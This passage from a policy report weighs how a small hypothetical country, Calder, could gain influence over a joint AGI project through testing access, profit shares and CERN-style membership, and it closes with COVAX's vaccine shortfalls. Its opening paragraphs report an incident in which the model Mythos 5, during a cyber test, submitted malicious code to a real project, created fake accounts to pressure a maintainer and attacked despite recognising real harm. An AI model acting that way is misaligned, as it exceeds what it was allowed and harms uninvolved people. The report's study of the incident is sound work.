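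The AI Security Institute's investigation of an accident shows that an outside institute can discover a serious fault in a model without taking part in training. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). The attack caused no harm. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then recreated the test in a simulation and studied the model's actions and written reasoning. Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

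The accident also showed that testing can be dangerous. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It resumed most of its work around the start of October, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Calder's institute would need similar precautions, and a core could reasonably insist on them before sharing a model.

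On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. An official explained that the developers were American and that Washington wanted to secure US systems first (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 to a group of US organisations without giving it to the institute. The request also covered Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

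Washington reversed the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days and notes that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. During an interruption, it can only test the versions on sale, whose safeguards may hide what a model can do. Britain is a close US ally and would be a founding member of both Intelsat for AGI and CERN for AI, so Calder would have much less influence than Britain if its access stopped.

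### A network for sharing methods

National institutes also work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which Britain coordinates. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

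The network's first joint test took place in October and November 2024. American, British and Singaporean teams tested Llama 3.1 405B on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages, and recorded how their choices of settings and prompts affected the results. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes the method. Meta had published the model's weights, so the teams didn't need privileged access.

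A second exercise examined whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists nine of the ten members as participants, all except the United States. A third tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity problems, according to the Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). In July 2026 the members discussed the difficulties of testing agents at a meeting in Seoul. They have completed their first guide to good practice, which recommends ways to choose tests, draw out a model's full abilities and make results comparable.

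This work is useful to a country like Calder because Calder can join without a frontier developer or a large cluster. Its researchers could add Selvan to the language tests and learn from more experienced teams. But membership doesn't guarantee access to unreleased models, and the guide only makes recommendations.

### Knowing, advising and stopping

Suppose Calder's institute discovers the trade bias a week before the project plans to release its model. If Calder has only the right to know, it can warn its own ministers not to use the model for trade disputes. If it also has the right to advise, the project's managers must listen to its evidence before deciding, but can still release the model unchanged. If Calder has the right to stop the release, the managers must first fix the bias or persuade Calder that it is harmless.

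The UK's AI Security Institute has the first two kinds of influence when companies cooperate. It doesn't have the third and hasn't asked for it. Its paper *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) disclaims any attempt to impose requirements on developers and offers the institute's expertise for technical standards. The international network has no veto over releases either.

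The European Commission comes closest to having the power to stop a release from outside. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the European market, and it can fine providers that don't comply. The Commission has this authority because it regulates a large market, and the authority doesn't cover training or use in the United States. A research agreement with a joint project would not give Calder anything similar.

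The US government has had more influence over who gets new models. In July 2026, it was deciding which companies and organisations could use the latest ones and had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the government approved releases. Whether or not this control is called approval, it belongs to the government of the country where the companies are based.

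None of the three designs compared earlier would let a non-voting state stop a release. Calder could make the more modest request of a compulsory delay, with the project giving outside institutes each finished model for 20 business days before releasing it. The core could still ignore the institutes' findings, but it would have to hear them first, and Calder could use the time to seek support from states with votes. A core that was racing a rival would probably demand an exception for emergencies.

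### Leaks and consolation prizes

Safety research can improve a model's abilities as well as its safety. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of training on people's ratings of answers, which does both. Methods for testing models can also spread ways to improve their performance. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" helps testers measure what it can do, but it also helps anyone else get better answers.

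Outside testers also see secrets. Charnock and colleagues warn that people who test models for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Testers who can use a version without safeguards could also misuse it, for example in a cyber attack. Security is often poor. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) studies the problem for RUSI, a British defence research institute. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* says there are no standard procedures for ending testers' access, so some may keep it indefinitely. Accounts that expire automatically and tests on the owner's machines would remove much of this risk.

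Calder's bigger worry is that it could be given safety research access in place of real influence. It might send its 20 best AI researchers to test the core's models for free, while the core advertised their presence as international oversight and made every decision itself. Those researchers might also be studying the wrong models. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post, warns of a growing gap between the models a developer's own staff can use and those available to outside safety researchers. If the core kept its strongest model for internal work, Calder could spend a year testing one that the core had already surpassed.

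The French national institute has suggested that evaluators with limited resources establish, before starting a test, which decision it will inform and what result would change that decision. If no result could change the project's plans or Calder's own, Calder should give its researchers other work.

Defenders of research access can reply that findings matter even without a veto. Charnock and colleagues argue that outside testing increases trust among governments, regulators and customers, which gives a developer a reason to allow it and to fix what testers find. Calder's health ministry could refuse to buy a model that failed its institute's tests, and if 30 other countries did the same, the project would lose substantial revenue. Voters in the core states might also object if they learned their governments had ignored a warning. This pressure is limited, however, because a developer can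 still sell elsewhere. Anthropic, for example, could still release Mythos 5.1 to US customers without the British institute's tests.

Public pressure also depends on the right to publish, because voters and foreign buyers would never hear of Calder's findings if the project could keep them all secret. Canada's institute recommends that evaluators explain their purpose and methods but withhold details that would help someone build a weapon or get past safeguards. Even if it couldn't publish, Calder would keep its trained staff and testing methods, which can be valuable in themselves. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit Britain's AI testing industry with 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year for the economy.

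### What rivals can study together

Some safety research requires little trust between the participants. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

Bucknall and colleagues looked for AI topics with similar advantages. They considered whether cooperation would advance AI in general, help a rival catch up, reveal other national secrets or give someone a chance to cause harm. Joint work on testing models and on shared research infrastructure seemed riskier than work on common protocols or verification. Protocols mostly contain what everyone already knows, such as what counts as an AI incident and who should report it. Verification means checking a claim, for example that a training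 run used no more than an agreed amount of computation.

Verification has risks too. An inspector in a data centre might learn how its security works, and a state that helped design the checking equipment might hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools openly and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw.

For an outer-tier state, verification may be the most valuable of these topics. Calder's researchers could help design a tool to measure the computation used in a training run, and they wouldn't need to see a frontier model to do it, so the core would have little reason to exclude them. The core would want such a tool to check that Calder was keeping to the training limit. If the treaty allowed inspections in both directions, Calder could use the same tool to check whether the core was secretly training a model it had promised not to build.

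## What is a share of the profits worth without control?

A state that doesn't help train or test a joint project's models can still receive a benefit share, which is a claim on the project's profits, equity or products. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, even people who contributed nothing to it. They distinguish this from a right to a say in governing the technology, though they think people probably have that right too. *Democratising AI* (2023) also treats profit sharing as a separate goal, meant partly to stop the gap between leading and lagging nations from widening.

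Benefit shares come in several forms, and a claimant's position when a payment fails to arrive depends heavily on the form.

| Form | Who measures it | Who pays | What a claimant can do if payment stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-voting equity | The company's accountants and auditors | The company, when its board declares a dividend | Sue where the company is registered, or sell the shares |
| Fixed part of profits | Whoever keeps the project's accounts | The project | Use any dispute procedure in the contract or treaty |
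| Cheap or free service | The supplier | The supplier, through lost revenue | Find another supplier |
| Funds for development | The donors | Governments or companies | Appeal to the donors |
| Newly valuable resources | Nobody yet | Whoever controls the resources | Complain through diplomats |

Equity is the only form of claim on the profits that gives the holder something to sell. Forethought's draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI promises countries in good standing "a fraction of the profits" in one place and equity in another, and doesn't specify whether they could sell the equity. If they couldn't, it would be little more than a profit share.

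Cheap AI service helps only people who can afford it and get online. Dennis, Manning, Clare and colleagues estimated in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that a month of moderate use of a leading model cost about $18, or 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. A supplier could charge poor countries less, but customers elsewhere might then buy at the lower price. About a third of the world's people also lack reliable internet access.

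Development funds depend on donors keeping their promises, and in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a public body could instead buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. That body would own its source of income, so it wouldn't have to ask donors for money every year.

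The promise of newly valuable resources is the vaguest. For example, if AI made asteroid mining profitable, the fictional outer-tier country Calder might receive a claim to minerals that only the core had the machines to reach.

### Pledging profits before they exist

The idea of committing AI profits in advance owes much to *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019). It proposes that AI companies promise to donate part of any extremely large profits, and that they make the promise while such profits are still unlikely, because it costs little then. The share owed rises with the company's profit as a percentage of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. The company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world product, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

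Their example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion. The 1% rate applies to $2.412 trillion of the profit and the 20% rate to $2.32 trillion:

$24.12 billion + $464 billion = $488.12 billion

The company would give away just under a tenth of its profit. O'Keefe and colleagues think American directors could lawfully sign such a pledge, because courts judge a corporate gift by its expected cost when it is promised. They compare the pledge to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which looked modest then but later brought him more than $5.3 billion.

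They accept that taxing the profits might be better, but a pledge needs only the company's agreement, and the money can cross borders more easily than most tax revenue. They also worry that companies would use accounting or contract loopholes to avoid paying, or refuse to pay at all. Companies can sign the pledge easily because its expected cost is low, but that doesn't make them more likely to honour it. OpenAI began with a cap on investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to a nonprofit. By the time Dennis and colleagues wrote in 2025, it was reportedly planning to drop this model to attract investors.

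Newer pledges give the company more discretion. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company will commit 5% of its shares to a fund if stockholders approve, and its board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. At a valuation of $1 trillion, the first 5% would be worth $50 billion. But Anthropic will own the fund outright. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that the fund's legal form has no minimum payout, whereas an American foundation must distribute at least 5% of its endowment's value. Anthropic has not said who will benefit, so no country could claim that the fund owed it anything.

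Some promises exclude foreigners altogether. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports that Elon Musk promised a share of SpaceX "to every kid in America".

### Dividing a tenth of the equity

Intelsat for AGI has an actual formula for the 10% of equity it reserves for countries in good standing. It divides half of this equally among the countries and half by population. Suppose the project pays out $1 trillion in a year, and every member of the United Nations except the nine founders qualifies. That makes 184 states with about 7.4 billion people, and each half of the reserve receives $50 billion. A country of 57 million, roughly the population of Kenya, would get:

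$50 billion ÷ 184 ≈ $272 million

$50 billion × 57 million ÷ 7.4 billion ≈ $385 million

The total is about $657 million, or $11.52 a person. Calder, with ten million people, would get $339 million, or $34 a person. In the earlier example it owned a 1% share of the project, which would bring it $10 billion, but this formula gives it only 0.034%.

The half of the reserve that is split equally between countries greatly favours small ones. An island state with 10,000 people would receive about $27,000 per person, while India would receive less than $7. This is a poor way to discourage rival projects, since India is far more capable of training a large model.

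The draft also gives members every benefit that non-members receive. Read literally, this would let the founders take part of the reserve too, and the country of 57 million would get about $607 million. If China lost its good standing and the others divided its portion, the share of the country of 57 million would rise to about $749 million. The countries still in good standing would therefore gain financially whenever the members excluded one.

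On a $1 trillion profit, a company bound by the Windfall Clause would owe $8.8 billion if world product were $120 trillion, roughly its current size. Intelsat for AGI would give $100 billion of the same profit to the reserve. In the 2060 example, the two amounts would be almost the same.

### How the payment shrinks

The calculation assumes that the project distributes $1 trillion, but it could earn that much and distribute far less.

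| What happens | Amount paid out | Country of 57 million | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project distributes all its profit | $1 trillion | $657 million | $11.52 |
| The contractor's fee rises by $400 billion | $600 billion | $394 million | $6.91 |
| 90% goes into the next training run | $100 billion | $66 million | $1.15 |
| Prices fall until the project breaks even | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
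| Profit grows tenfold | $10 trillion | $6.6 billion | $115 |

Reinvestment is the most likely of these. Forethought wants the project's training runs to be perhaps three or ten times larger than the $1 trillion run it already expects by the end of the decade. Shareholders usually tolerate reinvestment because it makes their shares more valuable. A country that could neither sell its equity nor outvote the United States would have to wait for a dividend. Dividends aren't on the draft's list of major decisions, so the United States could set them alone with its 52% of the votes.

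The project would hire companies to do the work, and their fees would reduce its profits. For every dollar of profit paid to an American contractor instead, the US government would lose 52 cents in dividends, but the whole dollar would go to a company it could tax. Countries in good standing would lose ten cents and get nothing back. A two-thirds vote could also transfer the right to sell the models to a private company, which would then earn the profits.

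Low prices can benefit outsiders. Kenya, with 57 million people, has a claim to about 0.066% of the profit. If it buys more than 0.066% of the project's services, a general price cut saves it more than it loses in dividends. Kenya produces about 0.1% of world output, so it might well buy enough to come out ahead. If only members got the discount, Kenya would lose, because its dividends would fall and it would save nothing on services.

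### Buying a stake

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that outsiders buy their share of the profits. One or more companies would develop AGI under the host government's rules, and people and governments around the world could invest. Even rival powers could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country.

Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, while the others might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. He would like both votes and profits to be widely spread, but these classes could give most of the votes to people who receive little of the profit. If 99 of every 100 shares had one vote and the other had 1,000, the owners of the 1,000-vote shares would have 91% of the votes and 1% of the profits.

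Bostrom argues that a project owned through the stock market would still be fairer than one owned by the US government, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when everyone has an equal share to nearly 1 when one person has everything. It would be about 0.96 for the US project, even if all Americans shared it equally. For world stock ownership it is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, which is a small improvement. Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence, and suggests that governments or charities could buy shares for them.

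Those shares could be expensive. Intelsat for AGI would give the country of 57 million its stake for free. If investors valued the project at 20 times its yearly profit of $1 trillion, buying the same stake would cost about $13 billion. A government that bought years earlier might pay far less, but it would risk choosing a company that failed.

In return, the buyer gets the protection of ordinary property law, which Bostrom thinks may be more reliable than a new treaty. The main danger is that a government will expropriate the company, either by seizing it or by taking most of its value through punitive taxes or forced sales. Bostrom thinks an AGI company would be more vulnerable to this than an arms manufacturer, because it would employ few people, earn enormous profits and be central to national security.

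He suggests several defences. The host government could promise in a treaty not to nationalise the company. The company could keep some of its data centres and model weights abroad. Foreign governments could hold keys to a remote switch that would stop the American data centres unless enough of those governments kept sending approval. And if powerful people in the host country owned shares, they would have their own reasons to oppose a seizure.

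Most of these defences work by making expropriation more damaging to the host government, so they are weakest when that government believes its survival depends on controlling AGI. Using the switch would also cut off the income the shareholders wanted to protect. Even without a seizure, the host would normally tax the company's profits before foreigners received anything. Bostrom counts avoiding this tax as an advantage of the Intelsat model for other countries.

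Owning shares doesn't guarantee access to the AI either. Bostrom thinks the United States might restrict sales of the best AI for security reasons, even to countries that had invested. He also thinks a rival such as China might pursue its own project even if it owned many shares and trusted the United States to honor them, though the shares might make it somewhat less eager to race. This is a strong reason to doubt that income can replace control for a country that could build its own AGI. Calder couldn't build one, so it would give up much less by accepting income instead of control.

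### When the transfer pays for the state

Suppose Calder's government spends $20 billion a year, and taxes on wages and on what workers buy fund $12 billion of that. A transfer of $339 million would cover 1.7% of the budget, so losing it would be a nuisance.

If AI did most paid work and the $12 billion fell to $2 billion, the project would have to distribute about $29.5 trillion a year for Calder's share to fill the gap. That is roughly a quarter of what the world now produces. Half the government's budget would then depend on a status that other countries could take away. Because the payment would be far more useful to Calder than before, the threat to stop it would be far more powerful. The payment would also not replace the wages that Calder's people had lost, because the government would need all of it to keep existing services running.

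Dependence on the transfer could also change how Calder's government treats its people. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that cheap AI labour removes a major reason for countries to serve their citizens. A government that relied on payments from abroad would have less need for a healthy, educated and cooperative workforce to tax. The project could pay people directly, but Dennis and colleagues note that outsiders would then decide how to distribute money within another country.

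The essay also considers whether the world might become so rich that even a tiny amount of redistribution would let the poor live very well. Bostrom similarly observes that someone with ten solar systems could meet almost any personal need as well as someone with 1,000 galaxies. But he adds that many people and states also care about their position relative to others. A rich Calder might still be unable to defend itself against a core thousands of times richer, or to make the core keep paying.

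Calder could collect some of the money itself. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) argues that the country hosting an AI company isn't the only one with a legitimate claim to its profits, which may also depend on workers, data and natural resources elsewhere. One remedy it lists is source-based withholding, in which a country taxes payments before they go abroad. If Calder's hospitals and companies spent $2 billion a year on the project's services, a 10% tax would raise $200 million, more than half of what Calder would get from the reserve when the project paid out $1 trillion.

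Calder would measure this tax and set its rate without a vote in the project. The project might raise its prices, so Calder's own users could pay much of the tax. The members might also treat the tax as "aggressive action" and remove Calder's good standing. If the core refused to sell to Calder, Calder would have nothing to tax.

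## What rights do CERN's associate members and non-member contributors have?

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that CERN for AI is named after, has 25 member states that pay for its accelerators and decide what to build. Dozens of other countries send scientists, money and equipment but have no vote. CERN's largest machine is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring that accelerates two beams of protons and collides them. Detectors record the collisions, and physicists search the data for new particles.

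### Four ways to take part

Member states pay in proportion to their national income. In 2026 Germany's share is 252 million Swiss francs (CHF) and Estonia's is CHF 2.1 million, according to CERN's list of contributions. Yet each member has one vote in the Council, CERN's governing body. The Council's rules of procedure (CERN, 2023) require two-thirds of all members, or 17 of the 25, to approve a new programme of activities. The nine smallest contributors could therefore block a new programme, although together they pay less than 6% of the members' total. In Intelsat for AGI, by contrast, voting power depends on equity.

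Associate members pay much less than full members and get less in return. Tsesmelis (2017), then head of CERN's relations with associates and non-members, set out the terms in *CERN's Enlargement Policy*. An ordinary associate pays at least 10% of what it would owe as a full member. A country preparing for full membership starts at 25% or more, and its payments then rise. Both must pay at least CHF 1 million a year.

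The other two groups are observers and countries with a cooperation agreement. CERN says observer status has usually gone to states that made large contributions to its infrastructure. A cooperation agreement is only a legal framework, and separate documents for each project specify what the country will supply.

| | Member | Associate member | Observer state | Cooperation agreement only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
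| Minimum payment | Full share, based on national income | 10% or 25% of a full share, and at least CHF 1 million | No fixed fee | No fixed fee |
| Place in the Council | One vote | Open and restricted sessions, no vote | Open sessions, some restricted items, no vote | Only the sessions open to the public |
| Staff posts | All | Mostly fixed-term posts and fellowships, in limited numbers | Visiting posts, as agreed | Visiting posts, as agreed |
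| Industrial contracts | Firms can bid | Firms can bid, up to a ceiling | As agreed for each project | As agreed for each project |
| Who has this status | 25 states | 11 states, including Brazil, India, Pakistan and Ukraine | Japan and the United States | 43 others, including Canada, China and Iran |

The membership figures come from CERN's *Our Member States*. Japan and the United States also have cooperation agreements. Their observer status covers only the LHC and, for the United States, the LHC's planned upgrade.

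A country can move between these groups. In 2010 the Council opened membership and associate membership to countries anywhere in the world and decided to phase out observer status for states, according to CERN's *Hundred and Fifty-Fifth Session of Council* (2010). A country that wants full membership must first spend at least two years as an associate, and the existing members must then admit it unanimously. Estonia completed this process in 2024 and Slovenia in 2025.

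### What India's fee buys

India became an associate in 2017 and pays CHF 18.9 million in 2026. If that is the minimum 10%, full membership would cost India about CHF 189 million, slightly more than Britain pays. India gets a large discount, but it pays more than each of 11 full members, including Romania, Finland and Portugal, which, unlike India, have votes.

Countries can take part in CERN's physics without being associate members. India agreed to contribute to the LHC's accelerator in 1996, two decades before it became an associate. Irish universities were working on three of the LHC's experiments before Ireland became one, according to AlphaGalileo's *Ireland to become an Associate Member State of CERN*. Paying the associate's fee mainly adds access to jobs, contracts and information. Indian citizens can apply for fixed-term posts, Indian firms can bid for CERN's business, and Indian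 representatives can attend restricted sessions of the Council. CERN sets the ceiling on contracts with reference to the country's contribution, so an associate that pays little can't win a large share of them.

At the end of 2023, India accounted for 145 of CERN's 12,370 users, the visiting scientists who do most of the research, according to Tsesmelis (2024). Pakistan, which is paying CERN CHF 2 million in 2026, had 30.

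Similar terms in a joint AGI project would slightly improve the position of Calder, the hypothetical outer-tier country. Calder could read a proposal to change the model's medical advice before the core members voted, and argue against it in the meeting, but it could not vote.

### The American contribution to the LHC

The United States signed its agreement with CERN in December 1997, about four years after Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, an accelerator under construction in Texas that would have been larger than CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Some members of Congress resented what they saw as Europe's lack of support for the Texas project. In March 1997 Joe Barton, a Texas congressman, attacked the plan to pay for the LHC, and the chairman of the House Science Committee then led an effort to change the draft agreement. The article *Revised LHC deal quiets congress*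 reported that the new version would guarantee American scientists a role in research at the LHC.

Under the final agreement, the United States contributed $531 million in goods and services. The agreement capped the contribution at that amount, which was about 10% of the cost of the collider and its detectors, according to the American Institute of Physics report *U.S. and CERN Sign LHC Agreement* (1997). According to CERN (1997), $331 million paid for parts of two detectors, ATLAS and CMS, and $200 million went to the accelerator. Of that $200 million, three US national laboratories used $110 million to design and produce advanced systems, and the other $90 million was spent on purchases from American companies.

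Most of this money therefore supported American laboratories and firms. The United States also gained access to a kind of machine it no longer planned to build itself. About a quarter of its experimental particle physicists expected to do research there, and more than 550 were already helping to design and build the detectors. Eleven days after the signing, American representatives attended the Council as official observers for the first time.

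CERN also benefited from working with non-members. In a speech published in the American Physical Society's *US CERN Agreement on the LHC*, CERN's director-general predicted that contributions from the United States and five other non-members would let the collider reach full energy three years earlier. According to AIP's *U.S. Contribution to LHC* (2008), American laboratories designed and built the magnets that focus the beams just before they collide, and the United States completed its whole contribution on budget and ahead of schedule.

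The legal protection for all this is fairly weak. The Department of Energy's *Co-operation Agreement* (2015), a broader arrangement that runs alongside the 1997 one, renews itself every five years unless one side gives at least six months' notice. The two sides must settle disagreements about its meaning by talking, and can't take them to a court or any other outside body. Only intellectual property disputes can go to arbitration, and only if both sides agree. The agreement also depends on Congress and CERN's members continuing to provide money.

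### Who runs the collider and who runs the experiments

The American government has no vote in the CERN Council, but American universities do vote on how to run the experiments. This is possible because CERN doesn't make all the decisions about the LHC. Wells (2022), in *Organization and governance of the large LHC experimental collaborations*, explains that CERN's budget pays for the accelerators, with some help from non-members. Institutes from many countries build most of each experiment, usually by supplying parts, and then operate it together.

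ATLAS is both a detector and the collaboration of institutes that runs it. According to ATLAS's *Join as an Institution*, each full member institution has one vote on the Collaboration Board, which makes the major decisions. Institutions pay about CHF 10,000 a year towards running costs for each author with a doctorate, and they share the work of operating the detector. Whatever their countries, a university with four such authors pays about CHF 40,000 a year and one with 40 pays about CHF 400,000, but each has one vote.

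The rules at CMS are similar, though an institution normally needs at least three physicists who contribute to running costs before it can vote. Smaller institutions from the same country can share a representative. Under the collaboration's constitution (CMS, 2015), any country that pays and does its share of the work has a right to at least one representative. The board also elects the spokesperson, who leads the experiment.

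Researchers at institutions in non-member states can also be elected spokesperson. In 2024 the ATLAS collaboration elected Stéphane Willocq of the University of Massachusetts Amherst as its next spokesperson, the first from an American institution in the experiment's 30 years, according to a press release distributed by Public (2024).

The US government also has some influence over the experiments. Each experiment submits its running costs to a Resources Review Board, where its funding agencies meet twice a year. These include agencies from non-member states, so the US can question an experiment's spending without being a CERN member.

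CERN operates the accelerator and the Council makes the important decisions about its future, so none of these bodies controls it. A group that wants to build a new experiment needs approval from CERN's Research Board, which considers the science, the finances and the demands on CERN's staff and services. The Council makes the final decision when it approves CERN's medium-term plan. An American university can therefore help choose the leader of ATLAS and decide what the collaboration does with its detector, but it can't vote on whether to keep the collider running.

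### How Russia lost its place

Soviet and later Russian scientists worked with CERN under agreements dating from 1967. Russia became an observer in 1991 and contributed to the LHC and its detectors. About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine, CERN ceases* (2024).

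The Council suspended Russia's observer status two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, but most of the scientific work continued. In December 2023 the Council decided to let the cooperation agreement expire on 30 November 2024, which gave Russia almost a year's notice. This was a normal use of the agreement's terms, since CERN's cooperation agreements usually have the same five-year term and notice period as the American one (CERN, 2023).

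At the same meeting the Council ended the separate agreements that let Russian institutes take part in the experiments, according to CERN's *Russian Federation*. So an institute keeps its vote in an experiment only as long as the Council lets it take part. In principle the Council could expel American universities too, although that would hurt CERN far more.

Physics Today reported that about 90 of the scientists found posts at institutes in Europe or the United States and could stay. Russian citizens were still welcome if they worked for an institution elsewhere. Roughly 100 doctoral students who had to leave kept access to CERN data for a year to finish their theses. The Council also made an exception for the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international organisation near Moscow, whose scientists could continue existing work but not start new projects. Some physicists opposed the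 break because they thought CERN should maintain contact between hostile countries. Others pointed out that Russian institutes supported the war and worked on military projects.

CERN could afford to lose Russia's money. Russia had paid CHF 2.3 million a year, about 4.5% of the experiments' operating costs, according to Dawn. It had also promised upgrade equipment worth CHF 40 million according to Dawn, or CHF 50 million according to Physics Today. Replacing Russia's scientists was harder, and the experiments spent the period before the cut-off moving those scientists' tasks and knowledge to other institutes.

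### Would the same rights work for AGI?

A country that leaves CERN loses its place in the research but keeps access to the results. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. A physicist in Moscow can still read what the LHC's experiments discovered, and the Council couldn't take that knowledge back. Because a core can switch off an API, Calder would have comparable security only if it had the model's weights and enough chips to run the model. At CERN, access to a collaboration's own data is what most resembles API access, and the Russian students lost it.

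CERN can easily publish its results because they have little direct commercial or military use, and its Convention rules out military work. If a rival learns the mass of a new particle, no member loses a market or becomes easier to attack. An AGI project would have strong reasons not to publish a model that could do most paid work or find weaknesses in other countries' computers. CERN's publication rule would therefore probably fail for the most capable models, though a project could apply it to older models or to some safety research.

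A non-member in good standing under Intelsat for AGI would need a vote much more than the United States does at CERN, because it would have to limit its own training and might depend on the project's model for its public services. The United States can tolerate having no vote because the CERN Council decides about physics, and a bad decision there wouldn't disrupt American hospitals or weaken the American army. The cooperation agreement also doesn't stop the United States from building a collider at home.

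A joint project could let outsiders build parts, as CERN does, but only to some extent. An institute can build a magnet to an agreed design and send it to Geneva. Pre-training adjusts a model's weights together, so Calder couldn't make one section at home and deliver it the same way. It could instead supply Selvan texts, medical tests, electricity or a tool for measuring training runs.

These contributions would give Calder more influence if it could withdraw them later. If Calder supplied electricity, it could stop, and the core would have to find another source. Training data would give it less influence, since Calder couldn't remove its texts from a finished model. Physical parts are also hard to withdraw. In 2002 and 2003, CMS received parts made from more than a million brass Soviet Navy shell casings, and these were presumably still useful to CMS after the Russian institutes had left.

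The voting rules of ATLAS and CMS would be easier to copy. A project could set up a collaboration for safety research in which each participating institute had one vote. Calder's safety institute would then help decide which tests to run, who should lead them and what to publish, while the core continued to control training. The project would also have to guarantee the institutes access to the models the core was actually using, or their votes would give them less influence than institutes have at CERN.

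CERN's treatment of departing scientists is also worth copying. Calder could ask for a year to finish work already under way, and for permission for its researchers to stay if an institute in another country hired them. It would want the treaty itself to guarantee the year, since the Russian agreement required only half the notice that the Council gave.

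## What did COVAX's shortfalls lead African states to do?

CERN can share a discovery with every country because one physicist's use of it leaves no less for others, but a country that gives away scarce vaccine doses has fewer for its own people. This gave COVAX, an international scheme launched in April 2020 to buy and distribute COVID-19 vaccines, a much harder job. Four bodies ran it: the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN children's agency UNICEF, the research funder CEPI, and Gavi, an alliance that finances vaccines for poorer countries. COVAX promised countries finished doses but no role in making them.

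### Two billion doses

Almost every country was meant to buy vaccines through COVAX, which would use their combined orders to negotiate low prices and early deliveries. It had 193 participants, as Cooper, Jain and colleagues report in *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study* (2023), an independent evaluation that Gavi commissioned. Richer countries paid for their own doses and could either commit to buying a share or pay more upfront and keep the right to choose among vaccines. Donors paid for 92 lower-income economies, giving more than $12 billion, according to Gavi's *What was the COVAX Facility?*.

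COVAX was to distribute doses in proportion to population until each country had enough for 20% of its people. Calder, the invented country of ten million, would have been due four million doses of a two-dose vaccine, enough for two million people.

At first this rule did not account for vaccines that countries got elsewhere. COVAX allocated Britain 270,000 doses for April to June 2021, although Britain had given a first dose to about 20% of its people by February and 60% by June. In many low-income countries the share was still below 10% at the end of the year. COVAX had legal obligations to the countries that paid for their own doses, and it lacked good data on their other supplies. In September 2021 it began prioritizing countries with low coverage.

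COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered 957 million. Its earlier totals are in *Public health round-up* (2021) for early April, COVAX (2021) for June, and Wientzek and Seidler's *COVAX Deliveries* (2021) for September.

| Date in 2021 | Total delivered | Added since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | 38 million | 38 million |
| 21 June | 88 million | 50 million |
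| End of September | 313 million | 225 million |
| 31 December | 957 million | 644 million |

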